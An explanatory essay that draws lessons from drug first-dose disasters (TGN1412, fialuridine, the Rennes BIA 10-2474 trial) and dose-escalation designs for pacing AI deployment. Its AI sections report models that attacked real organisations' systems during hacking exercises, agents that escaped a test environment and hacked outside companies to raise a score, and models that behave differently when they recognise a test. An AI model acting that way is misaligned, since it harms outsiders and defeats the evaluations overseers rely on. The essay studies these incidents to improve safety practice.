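### Starting from the smallest effect

The Duff group also favoured basing the first dose on the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose expected to have any effect in humans. Investigators estimate it mainly from tests on human cells, which measure the concentration at which the drug begins to act. For TGN1412, this means starting from the level at which T cells first respond instead of working down from a dose that monkeys survived.

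Sims did the calculation for TGN1412 using laboratory results published in 2003. The mouse antibody from which TeGenero had derived the drug began to make human T cells multiply at 0.1 micrograms per millilitre. An adult has about 2.5 litres of blood plasma, so 0.25 mg would produce that concentration. For a 70 kg person, this is about 0.0036 mg/kg, which Sims gives as roughly 0.003. She cautions that nobody knew how the potency of TGN1412 compared with that of the mouse antibody.

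| Dose of TGN1412 | mg/kg |
|---|---|
| NOAEL in monkeys | 50 |
| Human-equivalent dose | 16 |
| Starting dose after a tenfold safety factor | 1.6 |
| Dose the volunteers received | 0.1 |
| MABEL estimated from human cells | About 0.0036 |

The volunteers received about 28 times the estimated MABEL. The Duff group estimated that this dose would occupy 86% to 91% of the body's CD28 receptors. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* later reported laboratory measurements of about 45% to 80%. Even 45% is high for a first dose of a drug that activates the cells it binds to.

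The starting dose calculated from the monkey data, 1.6 mg/kg, was more than 400 times the dose calculated from human cells. A gap this large should have been a warning, because it suggested that at least one of the methods was badly wrong. The two methods gave similar doses for a more recent drug, ERY974, an antibody that directs T cells against tumours. Its developers calculated a first dose of 4.9 ng/kg from MABEL and 3.2 ng/kg from animal toxicity. They chose 3 ng/kg, according to *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974*.

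*Beyond Body Weight* recommends using both methods for high-risk drugs and starting from the lower dose. For drugs that strongly stimulate the immune system, *Immunocytokines in cancer*, a 2026 review, recommends MABEL as the main method because the response can rise steeply with dose, but acknowledges that the starting dose may be very cautious. If the TGN1412 trial had started at 0.0036 mg/kg and doubled the dose each time, it would have needed five increases to pass 0.1 mg/kg. In a cancer trial, the patients in those extra cohorts might get no benefit from the drug.

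A MABEL estimate also depends on the assay. TGN1412 appeared to do nothing to blood cells in ordinary solution, so if TeGenero had based its estimate only on that test, it could still have reached a dangerously high dose. Human cells predict a drug's effects in people better than monkeys do only when the laboratory conditions let the cells react as they would in the body.

TGN1412 later returned to human trials under the name TAB08. *In or out of control* reports that investigators gave it to healthy volunteers at very low doses. The drug triggered the release of IL-10, a cytokine that restrains the immune system, which suggested that it had activated regulatory T cells, as TeGenero had intended. Trials in patients with rheumatoid arthritis followed.

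The drug's return weakens the argument that it alone was to blame. A usable range of doses apparently existed, and the London trial had started above it. But the later investigators had advantages over TeGenero, including better laboratory tests and the medical records of six men who had nearly died. Their success shows that the first trial could have started much lower, but not that anyone could have worked out the right dose from the monkey tests.

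### The limits of a safety margin

A safety factor corrects for people being somewhat more sensitive than animals. If a drug harms monkeys at 20 mg/kg and people at an equivalent of 5 mg/kg, dividing the NOAEL by ten is enough. The correction works because the monkeys do get ill at a high enough dose, so their threshold provides some information about the human one.

TeGenero never found a dose that harmed its monkeys. They tolerated up to 50 mg/kg, the highest dose it tried, so that became the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). When an animal cannot have the reaction that a drug causes in humans, testing higher doses makes the drug look safer. If TeGenero had gone up to 500 mg/kg and still seen no harm, the standard calculation would have allowed a human dose ten times higher.

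TeGenero would have needed to divide the human-equivalent dose of 16 mg/kg by about 4,500 to reach Sims's estimate of the MABEL. A safety margin that large might well have protected the volunteers, as the later trials suggest. But when a test cannot detect a harm, a margin can protect people only by luck, because the test gives no indication of how large the margin has to be.

Investigators can rely less on luck by adding a safeguard that does not depend on the same test. Treating one volunteer first would have limited the harm even if the monkey studies, blood tests and dose calculation were all misleading. A second animal study in another species that also lacked CD28 on the relevant cells would have reassured the investigators without making the volunteers safer.

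### When AI tests don't represent deployment

AI developers often test a model in an artificial setting, such as a mock company or a practice computer network, before letting it act in the world. They can make the same mistake as TeGenero if that setting lacks whatever would trigger the harm. For example, the sixfold safety buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy was useful only for dangerous abilities that the company's tests could detect.

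One response is to make the setting more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested four models in a simulated deployment inside an AI laboratory. This is closer to the intended use than a list of questions about how a model would behave. But realism is hard to judge from outside, since a test may lack a detail that nobody thought to include, like the plastic surface in the TGN1412 assay.

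Tests of AI models can rest on false assumptions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems while attempting practice hacking exercises built by an outside firm. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

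In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup. It thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. By September, it no longer considered this explanation sufficient. It had concluded that the models dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

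The September analysis focused on the most serious incident, involving Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the information it had received during the test, piece by piece. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence but did not act on it once it was absorbed in the task.

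The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the target was real. The model mentioned that possibility more often but continued at about the same rate. When told unambiguously that it had reached the public internet, it stopped taking its original route, but in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Mistaking reality for a test was therefore only part of the problem.

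Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed the potential for misconduct this serious. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. Anthropic built one afterwards, and Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Like NIBSC's dried-drug assay, this test reproduced the problem only after the event had shown researchers what to look for.

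AISI had a related incident in July 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) stresses that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI had also switched off some safety filters. The purpose, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), was to find out what the models could do. The institute's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts. Some of these actions targeted real people and organisations, but AISI knew of no resulting harm.

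These AI tests failed by exposing outsiders before anyone had decided that the models were ready. TeGenero's monkey studies gave false reassurance, but they could not themselves endanger anyone. If a model can act online, its developer has to treat a test with an open connection as a first human dose, however preliminary the test is meant to be.

### A model can respond to being tested

The comparison with drugs fails because an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug cannot do. A volunteer's expectations may affect how he feels, which is one reason trials use placebos, but TGN1412 would have activated his T cells whatever he believed.

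A dangerous model can look safe if it recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it realises it is being tested, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Its developer will see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of tests. Running ten times as many tests will make that estimate more precise, but will not bring it closer to the 5% rate in real tasks.

If the developer knew how often the model recognised a test, it could correct the result. Dividing 0.5% by 0.1, the share of tests that went unrecognised, gives the true 5%. In practice the recognition rate is hard to measure. Developers can count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, but Anthropic warns that models do not always write down everything that influences them. The unrecognised tests may also be unusual, for example shorter or easier than the rest.

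Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. A model that takes its task to be a hacking game may do things it would refuse to do to a real company. This makes the 30% rate in Anthropic's newer models hard to interpret, because in every case the model's output correctly described its surroundings as simulated before the model took a harmful action.

AISI met the same difficulty when it replayed its own incident for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling Claude Mythos 5 that the target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, better at spotting the test, or both.

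A good drug assay, such as NIBSC's dried-antibody test, also stays useful for later drugs because drugs can't learn about the test. An AI test may become less useful for later models. A model's training data may include descriptions of the test, or a developer may have trained the model on similar exercises until it passes them without behaving better elsewhere.

Unlike the doctors at Northwick Park, AI researchers can return to the moment before a model did something harmful, change one piece of evidence and run the model again hundreds of times. But these replays are simulations, and Anthropic is cautious about how far its own replays predict behaviour in the real world.

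A developer can still use the reasoning behind MABEL. Suppose a model has managed a $10,000 budget in a simulated company for a month without trouble. The NOAEL approach would be to divide by ten and let it spend $1,000 of real money. The MABEL approach would start from the smallest permission that has any real effect, perhaps a single $5 purchase that a person must approve. If the simulation was misleading, finding out would cost the developer $5.

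## Spacing exposures and waiting for delayed harm

Even a carefully calculated first dose can be wrong, so investigators also control how quickly they give it to more people. They treat one person, wait, treat the rest of the cohort, and wait again before starting the next cohort. These waits protect later participants only from harm that appears before the wait ends. In a 1993 trial of the drug fialuridine, the first patient's liver failed in the thirteenth week of treatment. In a 2016 trial at Rennes, the first volunteer fell ill on the fifth day.

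### Sentinel dosing and observation windows

Sentinel dosing means giving a new dose to one person first and watching before anyone else receives it. In the TGN1412 trial, a two-hour wait after the first infusion would probably have spared five of the six men.

In its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), the European Medicines Agency expects investigators to use sentinel dosing in every cohort, including those that take repeated doses, unless the company has a clear scientific reason not to. If the trial includes a placebo, staff may give one person the drug and another the placebo at the same time.

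The agency sets no standard length for the observation window. The right length depends on how long the drug stays in the body, how long its effects last and how much investigators know about it. A drug may leave the blood within hours but keep an enzyme switched off for days. For such drugs, the agency suggests considering monitoring until the enzyme recovers.

Investigators also specify the wait between cohorts in the protocol. They can extend it to review worrying results, but they need a formal amendment to shorten it. This is sensible because investigators are nearly always under pressure to go faster.

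Even so, a minimum wait can miss late harm. The guideline gives the example of a protocol that requires 48 hours of safety data, followed by a serious event seven days after a dose. If investigators start a new cohort every three days, the third cohort receives its dose on day six, one day before the event. The agency therefore wants them to review data from all earlier cohorts before starting each new one, so that they can at least consider the event before treating a fourth.

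Repeated doses bring a further problem, because a drug builds up if people take more before they have cleared the last dose. For a drug that the body clears at a steady proportional rate, the peak level eventually reaches R times the peak after one dose:

R = 1 ÷ (1 − 2^(−τ/h))

Here τ is the time between doses and h is the half-life, the time the body needs to clear half the drug. With one dose a day, a half-life of 24 hours gives an R of 2, and a half-life of three days gives about 4.8. The agency therefore wants the earlier single-dose tests to have covered the exposure that investigators expect from repeated dosing. But the formula describes only the buildup of the drug, and damage can accumulate even when the drug does not.

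### Fialuridine: harm after three months

Fialuridine was an antiviral drug for hepatitis B, a liver infection. In *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*, Peltz and Glenn describe a 1993 Phase II trial in which 15 patients were due to take 0.1 or 0.25 mg/kg a day for six months. During the first eight weeks, the drug acted strongly against the virus, and patients reported very few side effects.

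In week 13, one patient suddenly developed liver damage and a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The investigators stopped the drug for everyone, but Attarwala notes that other patients fell ill after stopping it. Seven patients developed liver failure. Five died, and the other two survived only because they received liver transplants.

*The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells* reports that four earlier trials had identified no toxicity. The main difference was that patients in the last trial took the drug for much longer. *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery* counts 67 earlier patients who took it for two to four weeks without apparent liver toxicity. That is between 134 and 268 patient-weeks of treatment, while 15 patients treated for 13 weeks would be 195. The earlier studies may therefore have involved as much total exposure as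 the one that revealed the harm. Treating another 67 people for four weeks would probably have failed to reveal it too.

In the last trial, the five patients who took no more than 200 mg in total, over less than four weeks, showed no toxicity. Seven of the other ten had liver failure. A 70 kg patient would pass 200 mg on day 29 at the lower dose and on day 12 at the higher dose.

Fialuridine interfered with the enzyme that copies the DNA of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. This probably explains the delay, since a liver cell can keep working for a while as its mitochondria deteriorate. It would also explain why stopping the drug did not save patients who still felt well in week 13. Animal tests provided no useful warning, even at doses a hundred times higher than people received.

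Within six months of treatment, three of the 67 earlier patients had died of liver disease and one of pancreatitis. Researchers recognised these deaths as possible delayed effects of fialuridine only after the 1993 trial. At the time, the deaths from liver disease would not have pointed clearly to the drug, because hepatitis B can itself destroy the liver. Following similar untreated patients for the same six months might have revealed an excess of deaths.

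The investigators acted as soon as they recognised the first case, but the damage to other patients was already under way. Starting patients a few days apart would have made no difference. To protect the others by spacing alone, the investigators would have had to start one or two patients more than three months before the rest. Otherwise, they would have needed a test that could detect mitochondrial damage before the liver failed.

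### BIA 10-2474: another dose after the first man fell ill

BIA 10-2474 blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like substances. The Portuguese company Bial hoped it would treat pain and anxiety. The trial company Biotrial tested it in healthy volunteers in Rennes, France. Single doses of up to 100 mg had raised no safety concerns, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*. Other cohorts then took up to 20 mg a day for ten days without serious harm.

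On 6 January 2016, six men began taking 50 mg a day. On 10 January, the day of the fifth dose, one of them fell ill and went to hospital. The next morning staff gave the other five their sixth dose, then stopped the trial later that day. The first man died on 17 January, and others suffered severe brain damage.

The daily dose was half the largest single dose that volunteers had tolerated, but the new cohort's total reached 250 mg with the fifth dose, compared with 200 mg for the earlier cohort after ten days at 20 mg. The timing fits cumulative harm but does not prove it, because the new cohort's daily dose was also two and a half times as high. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* describes a possible threshold that the earlier data gave no reason to expect. *Beyond Body Weight* attributes the injuries to the drug's action on enzymes other than FAAH.

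Reviewers disagree about how reassuring the animal tests were. *Beyond Body Weight* says the animals tolerated the drug adequately. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, a 2026 review, notes that some animals died as researchers raised the dose and others were weak and unsteady even at doses below the toxic level. Other drugs that block FAAH had been well tolerated in people, which may have made this one look safer than it was.

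Ordinary sentinel dosing would have done little at Rennes. If one man had started a day before the others, they would each have taken four doses by the time he fell ill. Protecting them fully would have required him to take at least five daily doses and then stay under observation before they took any. When a drug is taken repeatedly, the sentinel needs to be a whole course of treatment ahead of the others.

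The second failure was that staff kept to the dosing schedule on the morning of 11 January, when one volunteer was already in hospital. A longer window would not have prevented this. Nobody can say how much the sixth dose added to the other men's injuries, since they had already taken five. But staff could have withheld it with almost no downside while they found out what was wrong with the first man.

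The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline after reviewing the Rennes trial, as a regulator's toxicologist explained at *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*. The agency now expects a company to tell investigators and participants about a serious reaction before anyone takes the next planned dose. In trials on healthy volunteers, one serious reaction that the drug may have caused should stop all dosing.

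The warning did reach other companies. The FDA suspended all trials of drugs that block FAAH, including a social anxiety trial that stayed on hold from January to December 2016, according to *The effects of inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH) by JNJ-42165279*. Regulators took nearly 18 months to conclude that the harm was specific to BIA 10-2474, as *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* recounts. They were still right to stop the trials before looking for the cause.

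### How long a wait has to be

Both trials illustrate a simple condition. Suppose investigators expose one group and wait W days before exposing the next. The harm takes *a* days to appear. Someone needs another *n* days to notice it and connect it with the drug, and those in charge need *s* days to decide to stop and get the message to whoever gives the next dose. The wait protects the next group only if:

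W > a + n + s

In the last fialuridine trial, harm took about three months to appear, and the earlier deaths show how long it can take to recognize a drug's harm when it resembles the disease being treated. In the Rennes trial, harm appeared after five days, but the investigators took longer to stop dosing than the one night they had before the next dose.

The same calculation applies to expanding access to AI. In a hypothetical example, a developer lets 1,000 customers' AI agents send email and edit software, then waits 14 days before extending both permissions to 100,000 customers. The developer worries that an agent might send a private file to the wrong person, or introduce a security flaw into a customer's software that criminals later exploit.

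| | Private file sent | Security flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Days to appear (a) | 3 | 30 |
| Days to notice and trace (n) | 2 | 15 |
| Days to stop (s) | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 48 |

The developer can withdraw the email permission on day 6, eight days before the planned expansion. On day 14 it will have seen no sign of the security flaw, so it will go ahead with the expansion. Another 99,000 customers will then use the faulty agents for 34 days before the developer can stop the agents. Two weeks without a visible problem is therefore some evidence that the agents aren't leaking files, but almost no evidence that they are free of security flaws.

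Delays vary from case to case. Suppose half of all cases of some harm appear within a week, half of the remainder in the second week, and so on. If noticing the harm and stopping take three days in total, a 14-day wait leaves 11 days for the harm to appear, which is long enough for about 66% of cases. Doubling the wait to 28 days raises this to about 92%. Investigators don't need to see every case, but with few participants they may see none. Statistical methods can make some use of data from participants whose observation window is still open, but they can't detect a harm that nobody has yet had time to develop.

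A developer can also make a short wait more useful by monitoring an earlier sign of the harm. In the example, it could search the agents' code for security flaws every night instead of waiting for criminals to exploit one. If the search finds a flaw after two days, the total falls from 48 days to perhaps six. The fialuridine investigators had no such early test for damage to mitochondria.

Some harms depend on how long a single agent keeps working. Over several weeks, it may collect passwords, permissions and notes that it later treats as instructions. A developer could run 1,000 two-hour tests, for a total of 2,000 hours, without learning what happens in an agent's second month. Adding up patient-weeks in the early fialuridine trials could have misled researchers in the same way.

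### OpenAI's two-week pause

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the hack caught OpenAI's officials unaware.

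On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* later noted that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face hack.

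OpenAI used the pause mainly to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. The new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and OpenAI estimated that it uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Faster alerts shorten *n* in the condition above but not *a*, so a fault that takes two months to affect a model's behaviour will still take two months.

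OpenAI used the smaller runs to watch how models behaved, check its safeguards and gather evidence on alignment, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026). These runs resemble sentinel dosing, in which a small exposure precedes a large one. Two weeks could plausibly reveal a repeat of the July hack, which happened during a test, but not a fault that develops only in the largest run, because that run was not taking place.

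OpenAI was therefore right not to let the largest run resume automatically after two weeks. It also set a condition instead of a date for some other work. Cailian Press's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026) reports that OpenAI had restricted activity involving Astra from 7 August, and that much of this work had to wait until it met stricter security standards.

Outsiders could not easily judge the result. OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause after some of the work had resumed, and it did not answer Reuters' question about when the slowdown had begun. Liu reports that some readers asked what evidence would show that the new safeguards worked, while others suspected that a developer could use a safety pause to explain away a disappointing training run. A drug company avoids much of this suspicion by setting the terms of a wait in its protocol.

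### Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait

Anthropic announced two waits on 30 November 2026. One was a delay to its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

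Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gave a much lower figure. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though he thought the model behind this estimate gave a slightly low result. Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed, so much of the progress is not held up.

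These two views are compatible, because six weeks may be enough to repair a company's security even if it barely slows AI progress. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number fixed does not show how many serious issues remain. Anthropic could learn more by having an outside team try to steal its model weights before and after the repairs.

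The six weeks are closer to the time a hospital takes to equip an intensive care unit before a trial than to an observation window, because the next model does not yet exist and cannot be observed. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if its safety and security progress was unsatisfactory by January. That is a better rule than a fixed date, though how good it is depends on what the company counts as satisfactory.

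The other wait applies to each new frontier model. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using the model for capabilities research, the work of making later models more capable. Amodei wants to stop AI from speeding up its own development beyond human control. The Straits Times reports that METR had found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Amodei recommended that legislation set a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

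Lifland expects the 14-day wait to matter more than the six-week delay if Anthropic maintains the wait as AI takes over more research. He estimates that it would then postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These are all medians of wide ranges. The estimates for the longer wait also assume, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

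In early 2026, a frontier model was released about every 49 days. At that pace, a company that had to wait 14 days before using each new model would still do most of its research with its newest one, while a company that had to wait 60 days would often have a newer model before it could use the last one.

A wait can slow research even if nobody observes the model during it. To also use the 14 days for observation, Anthropic would need to use the model for other work and decide beforehand what to look for. Two weeks of closely monitored use might reveal that a model tampers with its logs or breaks into systems to finish a task. The same two weeks would be much less likely to reveal subtle errors that a model introduces into research, because staff might not find them until they had trained the next model and tested it months later.

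AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that a developer wait perhaps nine months after training a model before using it for research. The public would probably use the model first, so the developer would have evidence from wide use before relying on it to build a successor. The delay would also postpone any opportunity for the model to sabotage AI research or shape the next model to serve its own ends. But after nine months without research use, the developer would still not know how the model behaves when it does research. To learn that, the developer would have to give it one small research task in isolation and check the work line by line before assigning a second.

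## Deciding whether to go up: the 3+3 rule and the continual reassessment method

When a cohort's observation window closes, investigators may have results from only three people. They must decide whether to give the next cohort a higher, lower or unchanged dose. Most cancer trials use the 3+3 design, a counting rule. The main alternative is the continual reassessment method (CRM), which re-estimates the whole dose-toxicity curve after each result.

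### The 3+3 rule

*Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* traces the 3+3 design to a clinical pharmacology course in Brussels in 1972. Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019), in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, describe the usual version:

1. Treat three people at the starting dose.
2. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, treat three new people at the next dose up.
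3. If one of them does, treat three more at the same dose, and go up only if none of the new three has a toxicity.
4. If two or more people at a dose have a toxicity, stop the trial and take the dose below as the maximum tolerated dose.

It is easy to work out how often this rule lets a harmful dose through. Suppose each person at a given dose has a probability p of a dose-limiting toxicity. The trial goes up if none of the first three people has one, which has a probability of (1 − p)^3. It also goes up if exactly one of the three does, with probability 3p(1 − p)^2, and none of the next three does, with probability (1 − p)^3. So:

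chance of going up = (1 − p)^3 + 3p(1 − p)^2 × (1 − p)^3

At a dose that harms 20% of people, this is 51.2% + 19.7%, or about 71%.

The table applies the formula to an invented drug with five doses, which is a typical number. Wheeler and colleagues cite a review of 197 Phase I trials in which the median was five.

| Dose | True toxicity rate | Chance of going up from it | Chance the trial reaches it | Chance the trial selects it |
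|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 97% | 100% | 9% |
| 2 | 10% | 91% | 97% | 26% |
| 3 | 20% | 71% | 88% | 38% |
| 4 | 35% | 40% | 63% | 21% |
| 5 | 50% | 17% | 25% | 4% |

A trial reaches dose 4 only if it passes the first three doses, and the chance of that is 97% × 91% × 71%, or about 63%. A trial has a 25% chance of passing all four doses and then treating people at a dose that harms half of them. In 3% of trials, the first dose looks too toxic and the investigators select no dose.

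If the investigators will accept a toxicity rate of up to 25%, dose 3 is the correct dose. The rule selects it in 38% of trials, a lower dose or none in 37%, and a higher dose in 25%.

### What the rule ignores

The 3+3 design has no stated target toxicity rate. Teams that would accept toxicity in 15% or 35% of patients follow the same rule and, on average, end up at the same dose. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics of various Phase I oncology* estimates that the rule's implicit target is about 20%. Investigators usually want a rate between 20% and 33%, according to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*, so the 3+3 design will often stop at a lower dose than they intended.

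Even a small change in cohort size affects how often a toxic dose gets through. A related rule, 2+4, treats two people and then adds four if one of them has a toxicity. It lets a dose with a 35% toxicity rate through about 50% of the time, compared with 40% for 3+3, because a toxicity is less likely to appear among two people than among three.

The rule also ignores results from earlier doses. Suppose one of six people has a toxicity at 20 mg, and then one of three does at 40 mg. The investigators treat three more people at 40 mg, as they would if nobody had been harmed at 20 mg, even though the earlier toxicity is evidence that 40 mg is dangerous too.

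### How far to raise the dose

The 3+3 rule specifies when to go up but not by how much. Investigators often take the doses from a modified Fibonacci sequence, in which each percentage increase is smaller than the last, as *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* explains. In a common version, the increases are 100%, 67%, 50%, 40% and then 33%, so a trial that starts at 10 mg would go to 20, 33, 50, 70 and 93 mg.

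The shrinking steps are a compromise between speed and safety. Early on, the dose is probably far too low, and small steps would give many patients a dose that cannot help them. Later, the toxic range may be only one step away. But the sequence is fixed in advance, so the steps shrink whether or not anyone has had a side effect.

Any design can fail if the doses are badly chosen. If the toxicity rate is 10% at one dose and 50% at the next, no rule can find a dose with a 25% rate. Wheeler and colleagues point out that such a trial will alternate between underdosing and overdosing people. If the doses are too close together, the trial will take longer, and a small number of patients can't show which dose is better.

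### The continual reassessment method

O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed the CRM in 1990. It has four parts:

- Investigators write down their best guess of the toxicity rate at each dose. This set of guesses is the prior curve, or "skeleton".
- They choose a formula that can raise or lower the whole curve, and decide how plausible each version of it is.
- After each cohort, they calculate how likely the results would be under each version. This is the likelihood, and they use it to update the plausibility of each version.
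- They give the next cohort the dose whose estimated toxicity rate is closest to the target.

One option for the curve is the power formula from the original paper, which raises every guess to the same power. *GUIP1* sets it out, and partial-order designs also use it. Because the guesses are between 0 and 1, a power below 1 increases them all and a power above 1 decreases them. In practice investigators allow a continuous range of powers and use software, but with only three powers the calculation can be done by hand.

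Suppose the target toxicity rate is 25% and the prior guesses for five doses are 5%, 12%, 25%, 40% and 55%. Before the trial, the investigators give a weight of 1/2 to these guesses being right (a power of 1), 1/4 to the drug being more toxic than guessed (a power of 0.5) and 1/4 to its being less toxic (a power of 2).

| Dose | More toxic (power 0.5) | As guessed (power 1) | Less toxic (power 2) |
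|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 34.6% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 25% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 63.2% | 40% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 74.2% | 55% | 30.3% |

The weighted average for dose 3 is 26.6%, the closest to the target. The investigators could start there, as the original method proposed, but many teams prefer to start lower. In the Viola trial of a leukaemia treatment, the team thought the fourth of seven doses was most likely to be right and started at the third. In our example, the investigators start at dose 2 and treat three people.

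If one of the three patients has a toxicity, the likelihood is 3p(1 − p)^2, where p is the toxicity rate at dose 2. This likelihood is 0.444 if the drug is more toxic than guessed, 0.279 if it is as toxic as guessed and 0.042 if it is less toxic. Multiplying by the starting weights gives 0.111, 0.139 and 0.010, which add up to 0.261 before rounding. Dividing each product by this total gives new weights of 42.5%, 53.4% and 4.0%.

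If none of the three patients has a toxicity, the likelihood is (1 − p)^3, which is 0.279, 0.681 and 0.957 for the three values of p. The new weights are 10.7%, 52.4% and 36.8%.

The investigators use the new weights to average the three curves again:

| Dose | Before the trial | No toxicity in three | One toxicity | Two toxicities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% | 5.1% | 12.2% | 18.1% |
| 2 | 15.0% | 10.5% | 21.2% | 29.1% |
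| 3 | 26.6% | 20.8% | 34.9% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 39.8% | 33.7% | 48.9% | 57.5% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 47.9% | 62.2% | 69.4% |
| Next dose | | 3 | 2 | 2 |

After no toxicities, dose 3 has the estimated toxicity rate closest to 25%, at 20.8%, so the next cohort gets dose 3. After one toxicity, dose 2 is closest, at 21.2%, so the next cohort stays at dose 2.

The results at dose 2 changed the estimates for every dose, including those nobody had taken, which is how the CRM makes use of earlier cohorts. If the trial goes on to dose 3 and one of three people has a toxicity, the estimate for dose 3 becomes 24.6% if dose 2 had harmed none of three people, but 29.9% if it had harmed one of six. The 3+3 design treats these two histories the same way.

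The method depends on the prior curve, but less than one might expect. The guesses need sensible spacing, but they need not be accurate, because the results correct them near the dose that matters. *A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials* gives 12%, 20%, 21%, 22% and 36% as a bad example, because the middle three doses would be nearly impossible to tell apart. Wheeler and colleagues recommend simulating the design under many possible true curves before the trial and adjusting the prior until the recommended doses look reasonable.

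### Overdose control, BOIN and unfinished follow-up

The last column of the table shows a weakness in the method. After two of three people had a serious toxicity at dose 2, the method recommends giving the next cohort the same dose, whereas a 3+3 trial would have stopped. This happens partly because the example has only three curves, and even the most toxic of them puts dose 2 at 34.6%. It also happens because the method's rule for choosing a dose ranks one 4 points above the target ahead of one 7 points below.

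A simple fix is to choose the dose closest to the target without exceeding it, which here means dose 1. In 1998 Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed a more careful fix called escalation with overdose control. Investigators calculate the probability that each dose's true toxicity rate is above the target, and allow only doses for which this probability is below a limit, often 25%.

In the example, dose 2 is above the target only if the drug is more toxic than guessed. After two toxicities, the probability of this is 75%, so the investigators go down to dose 1. After one toxicity, the probability is 42.5%, and they also go down to dose 1, whereas the ordinary CRM would have stayed at dose 2. After no toxicities, they can go up to dose 3, because the probability that dose 3 is above the target is only 10.7%.

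*Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* compared this approach with a design that raises the dose quickly in single patients until side effects appear. Overdose control estimated the maximum tolerated dose more accurately and was safer in some scenarios. But a strict limit can keep a trial from finding the right dose. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* tested seven designs in 15 scenarios and found that one with a 25% overdose limit often stopped early and had a low rate of correct selections, especially when the lowest dose was the right one.

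Many hospitals do not have a statistician available to run a model after every cohort. With the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), which Liu and Yuan published in 2015, they can use a table instead. Investigators divide the number of toxicities at the current dose by the number of people treated at that dose. They raise the dose if the result is at or below one cut-off, lower it if the result is at or above a second, higher cut-off, and otherwise keep it the same.

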